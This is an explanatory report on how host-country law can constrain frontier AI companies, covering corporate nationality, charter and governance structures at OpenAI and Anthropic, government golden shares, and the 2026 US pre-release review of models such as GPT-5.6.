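# Host-country law and frontier AI companies: licensing, halting development and vetting staff against espionage

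## Why an AI company answers to the country it is based in

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, develops general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It may be registered, employ people and run its computers in different countries. Its host country is the one where it is registered or has its main staff and premises, and that country's government can usually do more to it than any other can. Much of the law a host would use, such as company law, export controls, procurement rules and employment law, is older than the technology. US officials have already used some of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions on OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, and in June 2026 the federal government used export controls against Anthropic to get a model withdrawn.

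### What the company makes

A model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and at each step a program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts the data a little better. Further training turns the result into an assistant, or into an agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. The finished weights are a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

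Most customers never hold a copy of a model's weights. They use an application programming interface (API) to send questions over the internet to servers that hold the weights, and the servers send back answers. Government orders to a developer can achieve far more under this arrangement, because the developer can refuse a customer, keep logs, or switch a model off for everybody on the same day. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, no order to the developer will recover the copies.

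API access is not fully secure either. Anthropic has disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its terms or policies. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts believe much of this was distillation, in which someone asks a model an immense number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The distiller gets a different model with some of the same skills, but not the original model's weights.

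A state can step in at four stages of a model's life. During training the model is unfinished and only the developer has it, so a government would have to act on the company itself or on its supply of chips and power. Internal use comes next: the developer's own staff put the model to work on code and research before anyone outside has seen it. In a limited release a few chosen customers or testers get access. General release opens the model to anyone who pays, or, where the developer publishes the weights, to anyone who downloads them. (The stages overlap in practice, since developers go on training models that they already use.)

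Laws about products tend to start at release, but much of an AI company's work happens earlier. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of that went to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third to serving customers. The research share is a rough guide, since it presumably includes failed experiments as well as training and internal use. Still, a rule that applied only to released models would not cover most of Anthropic's computing.

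### An unsafe model and a stolen one

Governments use these powers to guard against two dangers. One is that an unsafe model may help a user break into a network or build a weapon, or may do damage nobody asked for while working as an agent. The other is that a foreign intelligence service, criminals, or an employee acting for either may steal a model.

The state must act against the two dangers at different times. Refusing permission to release a model prevents much of the harm that its users could do, but it doesn't prevent harm that the model causes inside the company, or theft. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and the partial versions that developers save during training have some value too. Theft also undoes the state's safety work, because the thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to comply where it used to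 refuse. A host country that examined every model carefully but neglected the people with access to the weights would be protected only against the developer's customers.

### Licence, order, injunction, request

A licence is official permission that a company must obtain before it acts. It can carry conditions, and the authority can revoke it. If officials do not act on an application, the company may not proceed, so delay hurts the company.

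An order is a command from an official to a company that could otherwise go ahead. The official needs a statute that grants the power, and must notice the problem and act in time. Once the order arrives, the company normally has to obey it while it challenges its legality in court.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Someone must first sue, show that they have the right to bring the case, and persuade a judge. This often takes months or years, although judges can grant temporary injunctions within days. Private citizens and rival companies can seek injunctions as well as governments, so an injunction is the only binding tool here that does not depend on the current government wanting to use it.

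A company may lawfully refuse a government's request, but it may have reason to agree because of what the government could do next or what the government offers in return. City AM reported in December 2025 that the British government had struck a deal with Google DeepMind giving British scientists priority access to the company's AI tools.

Real instruments mix these forms. Under US export controls, for instance, an official can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence for something it could freely do the day before. The letter works as an order that imposes a licensing rule.

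### Nationality, territory and effects

Before any of this, a state needs some ground for claiming authority over the company at all. International law offers nationality, territory and effects.

Nationality is the tie between a company and the state under whose law it exists. The classic statement is in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company, formed in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. After Spanish courts declared it bankrupt and had the business sold, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, most of whom, it argued, were Belgian. Belgium lost because the right to take up a company's case against another state traditionally belongs to the state where the company is incorporated and has its registered office, in this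 case Canada.

The rule concerns which state may protect a company abroad and does not settle which state may regulate it. The facts of the case are a better guide to regulation, because the company was Canadian but its power stations were in Spain. On 9 February 1948 three Spanish bondholders petitioned a court in the Catalan town of Reus, which declared the company bankrupt three days later. A court-appointed commissioner at once dismissed the senior managers of two subsidiaries. Trustees later obtained rulings that created new shares, cancelled the old ones held outside Spain and moved the head offices of two Canadian subsidiaries from Toronto to Barcelona. In 1952 a newly formed company bought the new shares at auction and took full control of the Spanish business. Canada sent diplomatic notes for four years, to no effect.

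Spain relied on territory. A state may command the people, premises and machines inside its borders, whoever owns them. It may not enforce its law on another state's soil without that state's consent, a principle that the International Court's predecessor laid down in the *Lotus* case of 1927. An AI developer's territorial links are its staff, offices and data centres. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its soil, and it can give orders to researchers who live in the country and penalise them for disobeying. A small local office gives it much less leverage. OpenAI's British arm had 110 staff on average in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). An order that stopped them working would surely matter to OpenAI, given what it spends on them, but it would not stop a training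 run in the United States.

The effects principle lets a state apply its law to conduct abroad that causes harm at home. An American appeals court gave the principle its best-known form in 1945, when it applied US competition law to a foreign aluminium cartel because the cartel had meant to affect American imports and had done so. Similarly, a state whose citizens use an AI company's model can claim a say in how the model treats them, wherever the servers are. Enforcement is harder. If the company has no staff or property in the country, the government can do little more than threaten to close its market. Italy's data protection authority did roughly that in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy but not elsewhere, and restored access about four weeks later after making changes.

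If a Delaware company re-registers in another country and changes nothing else, it loses its American nationality, and the United States loses the powers that depend on the company's American charter. The United States keeps its full territorial authority as long as the researchers, offices and data centres stay in the country, and its authority based on effects as long as the company has American customers. Re-registering alone therefore achieves little. A company that wanted to escape its host's authority would have to move its people and machines, which is a far larger undertaking.

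Even the change of nationality might not be recognised. In *Barcelona Traction* the International Court of Justice accepted that national courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", or look past the legal entity to the people behind it, for example when someone uses a company to evade legal obligations. It treated this as exceptional, and it set aside wartime laws on enemy property, which had gone much further, as a special case. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts statements of international law, later proposed a rule under which nationality also depends on where a company has its substantial business and its seat of management and financial control. Enabulele and Ewere (2013), in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, reject that draft and argue that incorporation alone should decide nationality. The dispute matters most to a state that wants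 to defend a company abroad, but a government that wants to stop a company with laboratories on its territory does not need to settle it.

### Three companies compared

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, a French developer, show how differently these links can fall.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Delaware, United States | United Kingdom | France |
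| Parent company | None | An English holding company, within the American group Alphabet | None |
| Staff | Head office in San Francisco; offices in Dublin, London and Zurich | Head office in London; other Alphabet companies are the employers | Head office in Paris; smaller offices abroad |
| Computing | Mostly from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX | From Google | Own capacity near Paris; rented cloud capacity |

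Anthropic is the simplest case of the three. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as its main office. The United States therefore has authority over the company through both nationality and territory, and Anthropic has many customers there as well. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) puts its worldwide staff at about 4,747 in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) lists offices in Dublin, London and Zurich, the last reportedly for research. Ireland, Britain and Switzerland can give orders to those offices and the people who work in them, but not to the company's American headquarters.

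The US government might also be able to put pressure on Anthropic through its suppliers. Anthropic gets its computing from four American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and, since May 2026, SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of the first three, and either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. If a statute allowed it, an order to these suppliers could hurt Anthropic about as badly as an order to Anthropic itself. The company has begun to lease its own data centres, but outside partners will secure the sites and power and manage the buildings (Forlini, 2026). The computing is not about to leave the country either. Anthropic (2026) said that the "vast majority" of the capacity it agreed to take from Google and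 the chip designer Broadcom, starting in 2027, would be in the United States.

Google DeepMind is harder to place, because the British company register suggests British control while the company's accounts suggest American control. In Companies House's *Persons with significant control*, as the register stood in April 2024, the only current entry for DeepMind Technologies Limited is an English holding company; Alphabet, a Delaware corporation, dropped off the list in 2019. The British company is active, and was still reporting on how promptly it pays its suppliers in July 2026, in DeepMind's *Published reports* (2026). But DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, shows how much it depended on its parent group. All of its £1,527 million in revenue came from other companies in the group, for research services. Other Alphabet companies employed its entire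 workforce, and Google LLC, its intermediate parent, had promised in writing to keep it solvent.

In its accounts, DeepMind also reported using 6.7 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2023, an average of about 765 kilowatts. Anthropic's agreement with Google and Broadcom is for several gigawatts, and a single gigawatt is some 1,300 times DeepMind's figure. Even allowing for the industry's rapid growth since 2023, 765 kilowatts is what offices and perhaps some laboratory equipment would use, so the machines that train Gemini must be on another Alphabet company's books.

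Britain can give orders to DeepMind Technologies Limited and to anyone who works in London, including some of the best AI researchers in the world, whichever Alphabet company pays them. But if Britain told the company to stop work on a model, Google could probably carry on with the same weights and a different team in California. The United States can give orders to Alphabet, which controls the British company. The American government therefore looks better placed to stop a Gemini model, though the British government looks better placed to vet the people in London who work on it.

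Mistral answers first to France, where it is registered and has its head office and part of its computing, and through France to the European Union, whose regulations apply there directly. The United States can't claim Mistral as an American company, but it can act on Mistral's American customers and on the American firms that supply its chips and some of its cloud capacity. This is awkward for a company that presents itself as Europe's independent alternative. France's own control is weaker than the table suggests because Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. France could order the company to take the files down, but everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working model.

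## Company charters, attorneys general and state shareholdings

In the United States, companies get their charters from a state, and only rarely from the federal government. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose Delaware, though neither has its main offices there. A Delaware charter lets a company own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it shields shareholders from the company's debts. In exchange, the company accepts Delaware's rules on who elects the directors, what duties the directors have and to whom they owe them. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, applies these rules, which govern how a company makes decisions and have very little to do with what it sells.

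### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this benefits shareholders financially. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

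The public can't enforce any of this. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, so $2 million is now enough. OpenAI's threshold was about $10 billion when it restructured in October 2025, based on the $130 billion at which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued a 26% stake. The company must report on its public benefit to its shareholders, not to the state, at least every two years.

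A shareholder who does get to court will probably lose. The law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which shareholders of MPower Financing, a student lender, challenged a rescue deal that could raise two creditors' holding from about 25% to about 85%. The judge dismissed the case. The shareholders had attacked only the search for better financial terms, and had not alleged that the directors were uninformed about the other interests at stake.

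This protection means that an AI company's board has little to fear from its shareholders whether it withholds a profitable model on safety grounds or reads the safety reports carefully and releases a dangerous model anyway.

### Revoking a charter

Delaware's attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer, may take the more drastic step of asking the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers, under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* subchapter. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) calls this a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. It gives the example of Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation. The court cancelled the legal status of the companies behind Backpage in November 2018 under a parallel law, after federal agents had already seized the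 site.

An attorney general would have a weak case for revoking a company's charter if the company released a risky model without breaking any law. Even if the attorney general won, the model would still exist. The company would have to stop doing business, and the court could appoint receivers to wind it up. Receivers normally sell a company's property to pay its creditors and shareholders, and the model's weights would be among the most valuable property. The court has wide discretion over the assets and might forbid a sale, but if it didn't, a competitor could buy the model and release it.

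### The conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got much more from OpenAI because it began as a charity, founded in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state.

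In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its commercial business from the nonprofit's oversight. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired an investment bank to study the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was ready to sue, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI’s pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. OpenAI gave way and kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation. In return, both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to object.

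The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's announcement set out the terms. The foundation alone appoints the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board oversees how the company develops and deploys models. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the commercial company but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the board's papers.

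This committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California's text describes this as an existing power that the committee will keep. The text mentions halting a release but not training. The committee also gets an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which covers development as well as deployment, so it could perhaps intervene earlier. That would depend on a separate contract between the foundation and the company, and OpenAI must give this contract to the attorney general.

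The duty to notify the state is narrower than the committee's power. California must get at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction of its own right to appoint directors, or a headquarters move out of the state. It must also get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware's announcement provides for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Neither state's document obliges OpenAI to notify the state before it releases a model, or when the committee halts one or decides not to. California's officials can ask at their quarterly meetings with senior managers, but a model could be on sale for weeks before the next meeting.

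The state can therefore protect the committee's existence but can't direct its judgment. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its powers, Bonta could take the company to court in San Francisco under the memorandum. But OpenAI wouldn't break any of these terms if the committee approved a dangerous model. Bonta could still sue the charity's directors for breach of duty, but that would be a harder case and would probably come after the model's release.

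So a lot depends on who sits on the committee. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former employee, objects that the foundation's and the company's boards were identical except for the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if they would be dismissing themselves. Another critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

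In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That view presumably makes him more willing to use the veto. But OpenAI's normal procedure still favours release. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough, so the committee would have to intervene to stop a release.

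### Who controls Anthropic

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general represents its beneficiaries. Its founders instead tried to protect its mission through the design of its shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
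| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

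The trust has up to five members, who have no financial interest in the company. It fills four of the seven board seats, and the founders' share decides who fills the other three. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, their share follows the public's votes. The share lapses once the number of founders in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. Employees have a small check on the trust. The board's nominating committee can reject one of the trust's four choices and put the matter to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

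It is less clear who could stop a model. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trust can elect and remove most directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the same document denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to refer a dangerous release to the board. The trust's surest method would be to replace directors until the board ordered a halt, which could take longer than a release.

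Even that may not have been available in October 2026. One of the trust's four seats was empty, so its appointees made up only half of the sitting board. The pseudonymous analyst loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the share sale. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. The analyst found no such mechanism in the pre-sale charter and presumed that it was in the trust's governing agreement, which is secret, so outsiders can't tell how secure the trust is.

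Neither the trust nor the founders' share gives a government power over the company. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US central bank, and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. But they serve as private individuals and choose their own successors. No official can appoint, dismiss or instruct them, so a government could only ask them to stop a model.

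### Golden shares and government stakes

A government can get a vote in a company by becoming a shareholder. The most powerful form of shareholding is a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. British governments used golden shares in the 1980s to stop foreign buyers from taking over newly privatised companies.

The United States acquired a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the steelmaker. The president can block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and Donald Trump made the share a condition of approval. The share has no financial value, but US Steel now needs the president's consent before it moves its headquarters or production abroad, cuts promised investment, or closes certain plants early. That September the company planned to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois.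 The government could veto the plan without going to court or holding a hearing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that the government would use its veto, and US Steel dropped the plan.

The Intel deal of August 2025 gave the government a much larger stake but much less control. The government took about 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using money Intel was already due to receive under federal programmes. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so a large stake on these terms would not let it stop Intel from selling chips.

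China's stakes are much smaller. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that another state-backed investor had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. One director can't outvote two, so the state's influence probably comes from whom that director represents and from what Chinese regulators could do to a company that ignored the director's advice.

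A golden share could let a government block a model's release if the company's charter listed model releases among the decisions needing the government's consent. To cover internal use, the charter would also have to list training or internal deployment. Getting the company to accept such a clause would be harder than writing it. Nippon Steel needed the president's permission, but an American AI developer needs such permission only if a foreign investor wants a substantial stake. At OpenAI, a new share with a vote on directors would need the foundation's written approval. At Anthropic, a golden share would require a change to the charter, which the founders could vote down.

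Buying shares would achieve even less. A government that bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose general votes to the founders by 49.9% to 50.1%, and buying any amount of ordinary OpenAI stock would not remove the foundation's right to choose the directors. Owning shares would also give the government a financial interest in the company's next release.

In the European Union, a golden share must also comply with the rules on free movement of capital. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the veto had no precise criteria. On the same day it upheld Belgian vetoes over gas companies, which applied to specific assets and could be challenged in court. If France wanted a veto over Mistral's models, it would have to define in advance which models it could block and why.

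## Pre-release government review in the United States

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it releases an AI model. Government staff have tested some models before release since 2024, at first under agreements with two companies. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered officials to design a wider voluntary review. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to offer a new model only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed, but whether it could really have refused is still disputed.

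### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

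Testing is voluntary, so CAISI can warn a company about a model but can't block its release. The public learns little from the tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI published some reports on models, but the administration told it to pause them while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

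### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and parts of the administration began to want earlier access to such models. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead.

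The abandoned draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, was hardly stricter than the order Trump signed on 2 June. The final order cuts the maximum time the government may have with a model from 90 days to 30. The Portland Medium reported that some companies had wanted about 14. Both texts rule out compulsory licensing in the same words. The final order requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary as well as the director of NIST, where the draft had only the latter.

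Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
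2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

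Under the order, the 30 days lead up to the model's release to partners, although press reports often describe them as leading up to public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The review also has no pass or fail result. If the testers find something alarming, the order gives them no power to delay the model and doesn't specify how the developer should respond.

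The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at attacking computers.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security, an online law journal, points out that Trump would have needed a statute to impose one, either an existing law, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped him otherwise.

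Section 3(c) gives companies weak protection. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to force two Anthropic models off the market. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that felt coerced into a review would need legal grounds other than section 3(c) to sue.

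### The release of GPT-5.6

The first big test of the policy came before officials had finished designing the review. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On 24 June Altman spoke to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Axios reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the government had asked an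 American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*) that it had shared names with the government, which gave feedback. Altman had told staff more bluntly that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported (cited in McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

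OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its announcement of the preview, it argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. OpenAI also reported that in tests on Firefox and Chromium, the software underlying Google's browser, the strongest version of the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. That put it below the level that OpenAI calls critical. Nobody outside the government can tell whether officials used a stricter standard, or any fixed standard, because the NSA's threshold was not due until August.

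CAISI carried out more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July the company announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quoted a source as saying that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

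On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, including Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that he did not say what the changes were. They could have ranged from a stronger filter to a shorter customer list.

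### The August framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Staff went through it with companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. Reports differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that companies including those three had not yet seen the details. Both could be true if officials rewrote the draft after the comments.

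The White House has shared the text only with the companies it briefed. Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
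| Government access | Up to 90 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release |
| Models with published weights | No exemption | No exemption | Exempt |
| Text | Leaked | Public | Secret |

According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials may have widened the review beyond hacking, or the classified threshold may still decide which models qualify. Several offices will share the review, and companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release. The work was less finished than the White House suggested, since officials were still working on testing standards and the roles of NIST and CISA in mid-August, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

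During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that's right, the framework would restrict internal use, which isn't in the order, and a company could be unable to use its best model for research for a month. The phrase might instead mean only that few people may handle the copy being tested.

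The exemption for models with published weights is hard to justify on security grounds, since nobody can recall these models after release. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer defended it by saying that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. This is surely true of Chinese developers, but it doesn't explain why an American company should escape review by publishing its weights. Some of the affected American companies aren't pleased with the exemption either, and told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

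The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share models with foreign governments. While the text is secret, officials can also change it without the public knowing. At the end of September, the administration added a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it.

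### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Dean Ball, who helped to write Trump's AI policy, agree that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that several steps together created this system, and that by August the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. He regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every company that releases a model afterwards.

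Ball (2026), in *Leviathan Waking*, makes the case with a parable about a country without a drug regulator. The government offers drug makers a voluntary safety check. One company, taking the word "voluntary" literally, skips it. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Other drug makers would presumably not skip the check after that. Ten days later, when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody knew the requirements for getting a licence, apparently not even the administration. (Ball has since announced a move to OpenAI, which has an interest in the question.)

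The White House is right about the law, since OpenAI would not have broken the executive order by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* made the same point about an earlier request concerning Mythos, which Anthropic could in theory have ignored, though this would have damaged its relationship with the government. But that damage may be serious enough to make refusal unrealistic, which is what Conner and Ball are really claiming.

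OpenAI's consent does not settle the matter, because a company might agree out of fear or because it shares the officials' concern. The delay was certainly costly, since developers earn back much of the cost of a model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up (Ball, quoted in Willison 2026). OpenAI gave up nearly two weeks of that period for an arrangement it openly disliked, so it probably expected refusing to be worse. It could also have thought that cooperating would get it a quicker process next time.

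A company's refusal to cooperate would be the best evidence. If a company released a powerful closed model without offering it for review, or against officials' wishes, and no agency punished it, the White House's account would look much stronger. If an agency instead restricted the model without pointing to any new danger, Conner and Ball would be right. The nearest case so far came in June, when, by Ball's account, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw a model, it did not, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls. That favours the licensing view, but officials had by then learned of a way around the model's safeguards, so they can say they were responding to a specific danger. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic got its model back on the market after agreeing, among other things, to coordinate future launches with the government.

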